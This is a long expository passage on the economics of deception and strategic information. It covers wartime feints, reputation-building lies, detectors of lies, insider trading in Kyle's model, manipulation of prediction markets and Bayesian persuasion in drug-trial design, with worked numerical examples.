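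The outcome of 1944 is consistent with this theory, which predicts that even without any messages, the attacker lands in Normandy while the defender guards Calais in 36 per cent of cases. But the theory cannot explain why the Allies spent so much effort on messages, or why the Germans took them seriously. In *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) also asks why the Allies, if they expected to be believed, didn't pretend to be heading for Normandy and then take the bigger prize at Calais.

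### Believers, inverters and rational armies

Crawford's answer uses level-k reasoning, the limited strategic thinking described in the last section. It again starts from truthful senders and trusting receivers, because he assumes that people first consider the literal meaning of a message, even an enemy's. A sender who expects to be believed will lie. A receiver who expects a lie will invert the message and guard the place the sender did not name. A sender who expects inversion will tell the truth, and each further step of reasoning reverses the choice again.

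An attacker who follows one of these rules expects to fool the defender, so he attacks Calais, the bigger prize, whatever he announces. Crawford adds fully rational players to both sides. They know how common each rule is and respond as well as they can.

Suppose that 50 per cent of defenders are believers, 20 per cent are inverters and 30 per cent are rational. Among attackers, 40 per cent announce Calais and land there, 40 per cent announce Normandy and land at Calais, and 20 per cent are rational. If the rational attackers announce Calais and land in Normandy, two thirds of the armies that announce Calais land there. Guarding Calais is best whenever that share is above 40 per cent, so a rational defender who hears "Calais" guards it. He also guards Calais if he hears "Normandy", because every army that announces Normandy lands at Calais.

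The next table gives a rational attacker's payoffs against these defenders.

| Announces | Lands | Against believers | Against inverters | Against rational defenders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Normandy | Calais | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Normandy | Normandy | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Calais | Calais | −1 | 2 | −1 | −0.4 |

The attacker's best choice is to announce Calais and land in Normandy, as the Allies did. A rational defender loses to this attacker despite knowing that one in three armies announcing Calais is bound for Normandy. The defender still guards Calais because guarding Normandy would let in the other two.

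If inverters outnumber believers, a rational army does better by telling the truth. If the two shares are swapped, announcing Normandy and landing there yields 0.6. Crawford finds an example in *Three Kingdoms*, a classic Chinese novel. General Kongming lies in ambush on the worse of two escape routes and lights campfires there. The fleeing Cao Cao thinks the fires are a bluff, chooses that route and is caught.

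The lie stops working if too many attackers are rational. The limit is three in seven when the rule-followers are evenly split between the two announcements. Above that share, a rational defender who hears "Calais" would do better to guard Normandy, so the equilibrium breaks down. Crawford finds that when rational players are common on both sides, they randomise, and the result is the same as if nobody had spoken.

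Crawford also concludes that rational attackers never try for the bigger prize in any sensible equilibrium. This seems too strong. With the payoffs above, the feint towards Calais beats the feint towards Normandy only if rational defenders are at least half as common as believers. Against 80 per cent believers and 20 per cent rational defenders, announcing Normandy and landing at Calais would earn 1.4 on average, compared with 1 for the Allies' feint. So his answer to the second puzzle works only if the attacker expects a fair number of rational defenders.

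The model can explain what Rundstedt and Cao Cao did, but only in hindsight. To predict whether an army will be believed, we would need to know beforehand how many of its opponents believe what they are told and how many assume the opposite, and Crawford himself says that evidence about how people begin reasoning in such games is limited.

### True reports, then a lie

Crawford's puzzle assumes that the receiver knows the message comes from an enemy. The Germans who read Garbo's reports thought he was on their side, and British intelligence had taken care to keep them thinking so. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, he wrote the Germans a letter with an accurate warning, but it arrived only after the landings. On the night of the Normandy landings, he tried to radio a warning a few hours before the first troops came ashore. It was too late to do much harm, and the German station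 in Madrid wasn't listening.

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a receiver who hears repeatedly from a source without knowing whether it is a friend or an enemy. The friend always tells the truth, and the enemy does too until a lie is valuable enough to be worth losing his reputation over. The psychologist Robert Cialdini described a waiter who used this tactic. He would steer the first guest at a large table away from the dish she had chosen and towards a cheaper one, and the party would then trust him to recommend an expensive wine.

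In 2010, David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel proposed a theory of why such deception works on people who should know better. A later laboratory experiment tested it with a game of 20 periods. In each period, the sender sees whether a hidden number is 0 or 1 and reports 0 or 1 to the receiver. The receiver chooses an action a between 0 and 1 and earns 1 − (a − s)², where s is the true number, so his best choice is the probability he assigns to the number being 1. He then learns whether the report was true. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a computer that always tells the truth, and the others are people who earn (a − s)², so they gain whatever the receiver loses.

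Suppose the receiver thinks that human senders lie half the time in every period. A true report is then twice as likely from the computer as from a person. The odds that he is facing the computer start at 1 to 4 and double with each true report, reaching 4 to 1 after four of them. He therefore puts the chance of a lie in the fifth period at one fifth of one half, or 10 per cent.

This calculation is correct if people lie at random, but a person who is saving his lie for the fifth period also sends four true reports first. Each true report is as likely to come from him as from an honest sender, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the record doesn't help the receiver tell them apart. Ettinger and Jehiel call receivers coarse if they know how often senders lie overall but not how that rate varies with circumstances. Coarse receivers update on the record as if the enemy had no plan to exploit it.

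If every enemy waited until the fifth report to lie, receivers would distrust that report and trust the earlier ones, so an enemy would gain by lying early. In equilibrium, enemies must therefore be indifferent about when to tell their first lie. An enemy who has not yet lied lies with probability 0.48 in the first period, then 0.46, 0.39, 0.20 and finally 1, so about 14 per cent of enemies tell four truths and then lie. A receiver who has heard only truths should put the chance of a lie at 8 per cent in the fourth period and 35 per cent in the fifth.

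Between 2007 and 2019, 417 people, most of them students, played versions of this game for money in Paris. In the standard version, they played five times, each with a new partner. The table shows how often human senders told four truths and then lied. The prediction from coarse reasoning assumes that a quarter of players are rational and the rest coarse.

| Version | Equilibrium | Coarse reasoning | Observed |
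|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| Only one sender in ten is a computer | 7.5% | 27% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 14% | 27% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 27% | 5% |

In the standard version, senders who waited to lie earned 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. In equilibrium, both should earn the same. Of the receivers who had heard four truths, 57 per cent had grown steadily more trusting and stayed so in the fifth period. Another 24 per cent had also grown more trusting but became wary when the stakes rose. Their expected earnings were 695 points, compared with 615 for those who stayed trusting.

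The match in the standard version is only weak evidence for coarse reasoning, because the share of one quarter was chosen to fit it. The theory does succeed in the version with fewer computers, since equilibrium predicts far less deception there. But when the fifth period counted tenfold, the observed 19 per cent almost exactly matched the equilibrium prediction. Neither theory explains the game that ended after five periods, where senders seem to have lied more or less at random.

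The design may also have encouraged coarse reasoning. The standard instructions told receivers that human senders lied half the time on average, but not what senders gained by lying. Human senders also had a quota of 9 to 11 lies, though it seems to have mattered little, because senders without one still used the tactic 28 per cent of the time. Telling receivers the senders' payoffs mattered more. Waiting was then more profitable only in the first two games, and by the last three it had no clear advantage.

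People learned more from being deceived than from practice. In the last two standard games, 30 per cent of receivers who had already encountered the tactic became wary in the fifth period, compared with 3 per cent of those who had not. When receivers knew the senders' payoffs, the figures were 60 and 17 per cent. An intelligence service may not learn this lesson until the landing it was meant to foresee, and it can lose that experience when its officers retire.

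### When a lie deceives

So far "lie" and "deceive" have had their everyday meanings, but a sender can do one without the other. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. Under this definition, whether a message is a lie does not depend on who hears it or what they conclude from it.

Deception does depend on the receiver. In Sobel's definition, message m is deceptive in state s if the sender could have sent another message, n, that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. More exactly, n must give s some probability, and the belief after m must be a mixture,

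belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out s),

with p less than 1. When there are only two states, this means that n would have made the receiver give the true one a higher probability.

A lie that the receiver fully anticipates therefore does not mislead him. The adviser in the last section overstated every figure by b/k, but his client subtracted b/k and learned the true figures. In the version of the army game without rule-followers, the attacker's lies cannot deceive the defender, because nothing the attacker says changes the defender's beliefs. An advocate who says only true things, however, can deceive by leaving out other facts.

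Sobel's definition allows deception even when the receiver makes no mistake in reasoning. In the first section's loan example, the bank knew that half of the audited businesses were shaky, so it was right about them as a group. A shaky business that passed the audit still deceived the bank about itself, because the bank would have known it was shaky if it had gone without one. Sobel notes that Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani use the word more narrowly. They reserve "false beliefs" for beliefs that do not fit the sender's actual strategy, which rules out deception in equilibrium.

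Sobel's definition gives an odd result for the rational defender in Crawford's model. The attacker announces Calais and lands in Normandy, and the defender loses because he guarded Calais. But hearing "Calais" left him thinking that Normandy had one chance in three, while hearing "Normandy" would have left him certain of Calais, since only liars say it. The true announcement would have misled him more, so by Sobel's test the false one did not deceive him, although it did deceive defenders who believe what they are told. That seems defensible, because he took a known risk.

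Sobel also applies his definitions of lying and deception to Hendricks and McAfee's model of feints, in which the attacker divides real forces between two fronts and the defender sees only a noisy signal of where they are. The attacker wants most of his force at the more valuable front and wants the defender to expect it at the other. In equilibrium he randomises and sometimes deceives the defender, but he never lies, because troop movements have no accepted meaning to violate.

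Philosophers have argued about whether signals without an accepted meaning can be false. In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms defines a signal's informational content as the way it changes the probabilities of the states. A signal misinforms if it raises the probability of a false state or lowers that of the true one, and it deceives if the sender does this systematically, benefiting itself and harming the receiver. But in equilibrium the update is correct, which makes it difficult to call the signal false. For example, if passing an audit means only that a business has an even chance of being sound, a shaky business that passes has conveyed nothing untrue.

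Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested distinguishing deceptive uses of a signal from honest ones by what would happen if they became common. Deceptive uses would undermine the signal because receivers would stop responding to it, while honest uses would sustain it. Manolo Martínez replied in 2015 with games in which deceptive uses can be arbitrarily frequent without destroying the signal's information.

A change to the loan example shows the same thing. If lending to a sound business earned the bank 90 instead of 10, the bank would lend at a one-in-ten chance of soundness. With few enough sound applicants, nine in ten audited businesses could then be shaky, and the bank would still be right to treat an audit as good news. This counts against frequency as a test of deception. Sobel's comparison with the other messages available can determine whether a message is deceptive even when its content isn't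 false, but it drops the requirement that a deceiver say or imply something untrue.

### Lies that leave traces

All these messages were equally easy to send whether true or false, but real lies often leave traces. An inflatable tank, for example, may look wrong to a low-flying pilot. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to the game that raises an alarm with probability β when the message is false and with a lower probability α when it is true.

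The receiver first allows for the sender's reporting rule, as before. She then multiplies the odds that the message is true by α/β if there is an alarm, or by (1 − α)/(1 − β) if there is none. A detector with β of 0.9 and α of 0.3 divides the odds by 3 when it sounds and multiplies them by 7 when it doesn't. If α equals β, the alarm is uninformative and the game is ordinary cheap talk. If the detector never errs, the receiver can always work out the truth, much as she could if messages were verifiable.

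Suppose the landing place is already fixed, with a 40 per cent chance that it is Calais, and the attacker chooses only what to announce. The payoffs are those in the earlier table. Without a detector, the defender learns nothing from the announcement, and the attacker's average payoff is 0.2. With the 90/30 detector, the attacker tells the truth three times in four. The defender believes him if there is no alarm and disbelieves him five times in six if there is one.

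Neither side can improve on this. A true announcement gets the defender to the right place with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/6, or 0.75, and a false one with probability 0.9 × 5/6, which is also 0.75, so the attacker is indifferent between them. After an alarm, his mixture of truth and lies leaves the defender indifferent too. The attacker's average payoff falls to −0.4. (These figures solve the indifference conditions directly. The paper's printed formulas for the sender appear to confuse the alarm rates with their complements.)

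The kind of error the detector makes strongly affects honesty. In the next table, all three detectors have the same 60-point gap between true and false alarms.

| Alarm after a lie | Alarm after the truth | True announcements | Defender guards the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | not determined | 80% |
| 70% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

The attacker mostly tells the truth when the detector catches most lies, and mostly lies when it instead avoids false alarms. Pawlick and colleagues prove a general version of this for receivers who gain equally from being right in either state. But the defender does equally well against either attacker, because she knows which kind the detector has produced. She does best with the balanced detector, which fits Pawlick and colleagues' numerical finding that the receiver benefits from equal error rates. With that detector, she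 follows the alarm, and the attacker gains nothing by preferring one announcement to another.

The detector affects the defender's decision only if she is quite unsure where the attack will come. With the 90/30 detector, she ignores both the announcement and the alarm in equilibrium if the chance of an attack at Calais is below about 18 per cent or above about 67 per cent.

A good detector can even help the deceiver, as Pawlick and colleagues found in some of their numerical examples. Suppose that the chance of an attack on Calais is 20 per cent and the attacker cares only about landing unopposed. Without a detector, the defender always guards Normandy, so the attacker succeeds only when bound for Calais, one time in five. With the 90/30 detector, the defender gives reports of Calais enough weight that she guards the wrong place a quarter of the time, whether the target is Calais or Normandy.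 The attacker then succeeds one time in four. The defender's average payoff also rises, from 0.4 to 0.45, because she loses less often at Calais, where defeat is worse for her.

Pawlick and colleagues apply the model to honeypots, decoy computers that the owner of a network sets up to attract intruders. The owner is the deceiver and may run a program that imitates real users' activity. The intruder has the detector, a tool that can sometimes recognise a decoy. The model takes the detector's alarm rates as fixed, which is a strong assumption for software. An owner who can obtain the intruders' tools can test and adjust his decoys until they raise no alarm, and the lack of an alarm is then no longer evidence that a machine is real.

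## An informed trader hidden among uninformed ones

The armies in the last section wanted their enemies to read their messages and draw the wrong conclusion. A stock trader with private information would rather send no message, but he has to place an order to profit, and anyone who sees a large buy order may suspect that the buyer knows something. Other people's orders help hide his, because many people trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value, such as needing money for a house, and the dealer who sets the price cannot tell their orders from his.

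*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models an informed trader hidden among uninformed ones. The receiver sees only the sum of the source's signal and real noise.

### How the order and the price fit together

The insider knows v, the amount a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of every trade, see the total order but not who placed which part of it. Competition among them drives the price to the share's expected value given that total.

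Before trading starts, everyone except the insider expects the share to be worth p₀, and the standard deviation of its value is S. The noise traders' order has mean zero and standard deviation U. The share's value and the noise traders' order are independent and normally distributed.

Suppose the price is p₀ + λy, where y is the total order, so that each extra share ordered moves the price by λ. The insider chooses his own order, x, without knowing what the noise traders will do. Since their order averages zero, he expects a price of p₀ + λx and a gain of

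(v − p₀ − λx) × x.

The informed trader's expected profit is largest when he trades x = (v − p₀) ÷ 2λ shares, or β = 1/(2λ) shares for every dollar of mispricing.

The market maker reasons in the other direction. If the insider trades β shares per dollar, the total order has variance β²S² + U², and its covariance with the value is βS². With normal distributions, her best estimate of the value rises in a straight line with the total, and the slope is

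λ = βS² ÷ (β²S² + U²).

In equilibrium both formulas must hold at once. Substituting λ = 1/(2β) into the second gives β²S² = U², and so

β = U ÷ S and λ = S ÷ 2U.

The insider thus trades just enough for his orders to vary as much as the noise traders' orders. Half the variation in total orders comes from his information, so observing the price removes exactly half of the initial variance in the true value, whatever S and U are. Informativeness, the correlation between the true value and the price, is √½, or about 0.71.

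Suppose the share's value has a standard deviation of $10 and the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider then trades 100 shares per dollar of mispricing, and each share ordered moves the price by half a cent. If the market expects the share to be worth $50 and the insider knows it is worth $60, he buys 1,000 shares. He expects to pay $55 and gain $5 on each share, or $5,000 in total. If he bought 500 shares, he would expect to gain $7.50 on each but only $3,750 in total. If he bought 1,500, he would push the expected price up to $57.50 and again expect to gain only $3,750.

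His actual gain depends on the noise traders' random orders. If they sell 1,000 shares, the total order is zero, the price stays at $50, and he makes $10,000. If they buy 1,000, the price rises to $60 and he makes nothing. Averaged over every possible value of the share, his expected gain is SU/2, which is again $5,000. The market makers break even, so this money comes from the noise traders.

Commitment would not help this insider if he has to choose a fixed number of shares per dollar, though it would have helped the bank in the first section and the adviser in the fourth. If he announced β in advance, the market makers would adjust λ to match, and his expected gain would be βS²U² ÷ (β²S² + U²). That is largest when β = U/S, which he already chooses without commitment.

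### A market maker who takes every order for noise

Naive conditioning here means treating the total order as random and unrelated to the share's value. A market maker who does this keeps the price at $50 whatever people order. An insider who knows that the share is worth $60 then gains $10 on every share he buys, so he buys as many as he can afford. If he can afford 10,000 shares, he gains $100,000 at the market maker's expense, and the public learns nothing from the price about what he knows.

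A smaller error is also costly. If she moves the price by a quarter of a cent per share, half of what she should, the insider responds by trading 200 shares per dollar and gains $10,000 on average. Of that, $7,500 comes from her and $2,500 from the noise traders.

If she later learns what each share was worth, she can re-estimate λ by comparing those values with the orders. The insider's 200 shares per dollar would give her an estimate of 0.4 cents. Once she adopted it, he would cut back to 125 shares per dollar, and her next estimate would be 0.49 cents. The one after that would be almost exactly half a cent. Each estimate is out of date as soon as she uses it, the same problem that made calibration so unreliable for letters of recommendation, but here the errors shrink quickly. This assumes that the insider takes each new pricing rule as given. If he understood what she was doing, he might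 trade less for a while to keep her estimate low.

### Why more noise does not blur the price

In Kyle's model, the receiver learns no less from a noisier signal, because the insider increases his own trading in proportion to the noise. The standard deviation of the value is $10 throughout the table.

| Noise traders' order (standard deviation) | Insider's trade per dollar of mispricing | Price change per share | Insider's expected gain | Variance resolved |
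|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 shares | 50 shares | 1 cent | $2,500 | half |
| 1,000 shares | 100 shares | 0.5 cents | $5,000 | half |
| 2,000 shares | 200 shares | 0.25 cents | $10,000 | half |

When the noise doubles, a given order is weaker evidence of what the insider knows, so market makers move the price half as much for each share. This makes trading cheaper for the insider, so he doubles his order. Because his order grows in proportion to the noise, the price remains as informative as before.

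This result depends on the insider caring only about his average gain. Kyle points out that it disappears if the insider is averse to risk, since he would hesitate to double his stake. An insider who has run out of money could not double it either.

Noise also does less to keep the insider's information hidden when there are many rounds of trading. The insider spreads out his orders to avoid revealing the information early, and the price incorporates it gradually. Kyle finds that as the time between rounds approaches zero, the price incorporates the information at a constant rate and reflects all of it by the end of trading.

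### Looking for the informed trader

In Kyle's formula, λ is higher when there is more private information relative to noise. Economists have therefore used estimates of λ, known as Kyle's lambda, to detect informed trading. They measure how strongly prices respond to orders and take a strong response as a sign that some traders know more than others. This method is hard to check because researchers seldom know who was informed.

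In *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) used an American disclosure rule to investigate that question. In the years they studied, an investor who acquired more than 5 per cent of a public company's shares and wanted to influence its management had to file a Schedule 13D within ten days, listing their trades over the previous 60 days. These investors, called activists, know before anyone else that they intend to change the company.

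The working paper of the same name, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), covers 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010. The information was valuable. From ten days before a filing to one day after it, the company's shares gained about 6 per cent more than the market, and the average activist made $1.13 million on a stake of $30 million. The trades were also large enough to notice. Activists accounted for about 5 per cent of trading in the shares early in the 60 days, and for 10 to 15 per cent as the filing approached.

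Yet the standard measures fell on days when activists traded. The estimated price response was almost 30 per cent below the sample average. Another common measure, Yakov Amihud's ratio of the size of price changes to the amount of money traded, fell by more than 45 per cent. Prices rose on those days, after allowing for market movements, so the activists' buying did affect them.

Timing can explain both findings. Suppose the insider in Kyle's model faces noise of 500 shares on quiet days and 2,000 on busy ones, and the market makers know which kind of day it is. If the share is worth $10 more than people think, he buys 500 shares on a quiet day and 2,000 on a busy one. He expects to raise the price by $5 in either case, but the price moves by 1 cent per share ordered on the quiet day and by a quarter of a cent on the busy one. An analyst who looked for informed trading on the days when the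 price responded most strongly to orders would pick the days when the insider traded least.

The activists' behaviour fits this account, since they were more likely to buy on days when trading across the whole market was heavy. They also avoided notice by often using limit orders, naming a price and waiting for someone to sell to them, especially before they reached the 5 per cent threshold. This helped because, as Fos explains in a summary for a Harvard Law School forum, the measures assume that informed traders are in a hurry and accept whatever price is on offer.

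An activist can wait because his information is largely about his own plans. Someone who learns of a takeover to be announced tomorrow has no time to wait for a busy day, and Collin-Dufresne and Fos suggest that the measures may work better for such short-lived information. But they also cite a case study by Cornell and Sirri (1992) of illegal insider trading on a 1982 takeover bid by the brewer Anheuser-Busch. In that case, too, the shares became easier to trade while the insiders were active.

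The trades may still leave traces in other markets. Collin-Dufresne, Fos and Muravyev (2015), in *Informed Trading and Option Prices*, examined options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. On days when activists bought shares, measures of informed trading fell in the stock market but rose in the options market. An activist who chooses when to trade based on conditions in the stock market may still be detected by options traders.

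### Traders who want to move the price

The insider would rather not move the price, but some traders want to move it and are willing to lose money to do so. They are a particular worry in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and observers read a price of 40 cents as a 40 per cent chance. For example, a candidate may bet on himself to look more likely to win.

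Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that a trader who tries to manipulate prices can make them more accurate. To a model like Kyle's, they add a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target the other traders don't know. They find that the average target has no effect on prices, because the other traders expect it and allow for it, just as the client in the fourth section subtracted her adviser's usual exaggeration. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading acts as extra noise, which raises informed traders' profits and gives more people a reason to become informed.

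The earlier figures show how this could work. If n insiders all know the value, each gains SU ÷ [√n × (n + 1)] on average, and the price resolves n/(n + 1) of the variance. Suppose finding out the value costs $3,000. With noise of 1,000 shares, one insider earns $5,000, but two would earn only $2,357 each, so only one person pays to find out. Now suppose a manipulator adds unpredictable orders, also with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The combined noise is 1,414 shares, so two insiders would earn $3,333 each. A second person therefore pays, and the price resolves two thirds of the variance instead of half. The manipulator loses $3,333 on average, and the ordinary noise traders lose less than before.

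An individual manipulative trade can still push the price the wrong way. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, distinguishes this from the effect of adding manipulators when other traders can anticipate them and respond. For that response to help, the other traders must suspect that a manipulator is present and have enough money to bet against him. His trades must also be unrelated to the truth, because otherwise they aren't noise.

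### Manipulators in the laboratory

Early experiments supported the view that prediction markets can withstand manipulation. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes one by Hanson and colleagues (2006) in which some traders earned a bonus for high prices. The other traders knew that the bonus rewarded high prices and allowed for it, so prices were no less accurate. In an experiment by Oprea and colleagues, manipulators earned more if observers made a particular forecast. They tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts did not get worse.

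Deck and colleagues thought these manipulators had been too weak because they had to bear their own trading losses. In their experiment, eight traders bought and sold a contract worth either 100 or 0, and each had a private clue that was right two times in three. Forecasters watched the market and bet on which value was correct. In one session, a manipulator who knew the correct value joined most of the rounds. He had a third of all the money in the market, and his pay depended only on how much the forecasters bet on the wrong value.

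Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all eight clues was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had extra cash. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Prices no longer reflected what the traders knew, although unaccepted offers to buy and sell were still informative.

The researchers deliberately favoured the manipulator and ran only one session of each kind, so a single unusual group of traders could have affected the result. But their design shows where Hanson and Oprea's argument can fail. This manipulator knew the truth and wanted to hide it, so his trades were not noise, and the other traders did not have enough money to make his losses matter to him.

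A manipulator who always pushed the price away from the truth would reveal the truth to anyone who knew his strategy, so he needs his orders to look like those of an informed trader. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, analyse a manipulator who wants to raise the predicted probability of an event as far as possible and does not care about profit. In equilibrium, he pretends to have received one of the most favourable signals, choosing among them at random. To counter this, they propose limiting how far a trade can move the price.

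### Five points in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation in a field experiment on Manifold, a website where people bet on thousands of questions in a currency they could convert into charitable donations at the time. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone.

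The trades therefore opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices, but it was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Many economists had expected such effects to vanish quickly. When Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled bets at racetracks in the 1990s, the effect on the odds seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes.

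Some markets recovered faster than others. Metaculus, which appears in the table, is another forecasting website, where traders could look up a separate estimate of the same probability.

| Characteristic | Share of the gap closed in a week, markets with it | Markets without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| More trading in the past day than in the typical market | 51% | 19% |
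| At least as many traders as in the typical market | 33% | 17% |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the researchers did not assign these characteristics at random. The pattern still fits their explanation that traders partly infer the probability from the price itself. A trader with no other information may take the shifted price as a sign that another trader has some. In a simulation of eleven traders with limited funds who ignored the price as evidence, only about 40 per cent of the shift disappeared. None of it disappeared when traders adopted the market price as their own belief.

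The markets were very small. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any in which a 5-point move would have cost more than about $2, and the average market had 27 traders when they bet. Few people will study a question closely to correct a $2 mistake. In a follow-up experiment on 110 markets where traders could win real money, they moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank but was still there on each of the next six days. It seemed to close faster than in the main experiment, though the sample was too small to be sure. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the largest markets, where billions of dollars change hands.

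Kyle's model gives a reason to doubt Rasooly and Rozzi's argument that a random trade should have only a passing effect if the market is efficient. A market maker who cannot tell noise from information is right to move the price after any order, including a random one. The price then returns to its old level only if a better-informed trader trades against the move. If no trader has good information, even a random trade can have a lasting effect without anyone making a mistake.

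The experiment therefore does not refute Hanson and Oprea, whose argument is about markets where traders expect manipulation and can profit by becoming informed. It does show that people should not count on other traders to undo a small, plausible shift in price. Such shifts hardly affect average accuracy. If prices were already well calibrated, moving each one at random by 3.5 points, roughly what remained after a month, would raise the average squared error of the forecasts by only about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50 per cent. But a manipulator only needs to move one price in one direction until the people he wants to influence have read it.

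## A drug sponsor who designs and reports its own trials

The traders in the last section could not change how the market recorded their orders. A drug company has more control over the evidence, because it usually designs, pays for and reports the trials that regulators use to decide whether it may sell its drug. A law can require the company to publish every design and result, but the company would still have a great deal of influence over the evidence.

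### An honest test that convicts the innocent

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow asked how far a source can sway a receiver without lying or hiding anything. Their example is a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge knows this and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the method and the result in full.

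If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge convicts nobody. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts 30. He does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. No honest investigation can produce more convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are.

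The judge understands all this and reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't make her verdicts any more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70.

The prosecutor gets 60 convictions only because he commits to an imprecise test before he knows its result. If he could change the report after seeing the result, he would always report guilt, and the judge would ignore him and convict nobody. If he could withhold a result but not falsify it, the judge would take silence as a sign of innocence, just as buyers take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality when unravelling works. A prosecutor who investigated perfectly would then get only 30 convictions.

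Committing to a reporting rule in advance makes a source more informative if it could otherwise lie, and less informative if it could stay silent but not lie. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) describes an experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2017) that found both effects by varying the chance that senders could later revise the rule they had chosen.

### What the regulator can commit to

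A sponsor whose drug has a 30 per cent chance of working is in the prosecutor's position. If the regulator approves any drug that is at least 50 per cent likely to work, the sponsor's ideal trial passes every working drug and 43 per cent of useless ones. The sponsor might get close to this by measuring an outcome that improves easily. Public registration commits the sponsor to its design but doesn't ensure that the design is good.

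The regulator can improve the design by demanding more. The next table applies the prosecutor's calculation to 100 such drugs.

| Probability of working that the regulator demands | Approvals | Useless drugs approved | False-positive rate of the sponsor's best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 43% |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 14% |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 5% |

Suppose the regulator would be willing to approve any drug that is at least 50 per cent likely to work. She still gains by announcing that she will demand 90 per cent, because sponsors then run better trials and she decides correctly on 97 drugs instead of 70. But she has to keep her word. If sponsors expect her to approve a drug that turns out to be 60 per cent likely to work, they will design trials that produce that result.

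These figures are for a sponsor that knows no more about its drug than the regulator does and can design any trial it likes. A sponsor with private knowledge has more ways to influence the result.

### Choosing the patients

Rivals in medical disputes have long worried about who picks the patients. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) quotes a challenge by the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont, printed in 1662. He proposed dividing 200 or 500 poor people with fevers by casting lots. He would treat half without bloodletting, his opponents would treat the rest, and they would count the funerals. Each side would stake 300 florins. Both sides would have wanted the healthier patients, and drawing lots was a fair way to divide them.

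Random assignment is thus a form of commitment, but researchers can evade it. Some clinical investigators have held sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient would get. Trials with poorly concealed assignment reported effects about 40 per cent larger than properly randomised ones. Random assignment also does not control who enters the trial. In an American energy-saving programme that ran 111 trials, estimates from the first ten greatly overstated the effect in the other 101.

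A regulator who expects the sponsor to pick promising patients can allow for that selection. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether she learns more or less from these patients than from patients chosen at random. In a simple version of their model, a patient's response x equals the drug's average benefit θ plus a personal deviation. The sponsor can predict the responses of k patients and enrols the one who will respond best. The regulator knows k and subtracts the expected exaggeration, so how much she learns depends on how much the best response varies around its average.

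The unit in the next table is the standard deviation of one randomly chosen patient's response. The exponential distribution has a long upper tail, so a few patients respond extremely well.

| Patients to choose from | Exaggeration, normal deviations | Remaining spread | Exaggeration, exponential deviations | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
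| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 1.93 | 1.24 |

Selection helps the regulator when deviations are normal. Very good responses are then so rare that the best of ten is usually close to the same value, and subtracting 1.54 gives her a more precise measurement than a random patient would. When deviations are exponential, selection hurts her because the best of ten behaves exactly like one random response plus independent noise.

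The main theorem gives a general condition based on the reverse hazard rate, r(x | θ) = f(x | θ) ÷ F(x | θ), where f(x | θ) is the probability density of a response and F(x | θ) is the probability of a response no higher than x. If r(x | θ′) ÷ r(x | θ) rises with x whenever θ′ is greater than θ, selection helps every receiver who would act more favourably on better evidence. If it falls with x, selection harms all of them. This ratio rises for normally distributed deviations and falls for exponentially distributed ones.

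The best patient's response is still informative here because normally distributed responses have no maximum, so a better drug produces a higher best response. In the second section, the signals had a highest value that every source eventually found, so the best item from a large enough pool gave the receiver no information.

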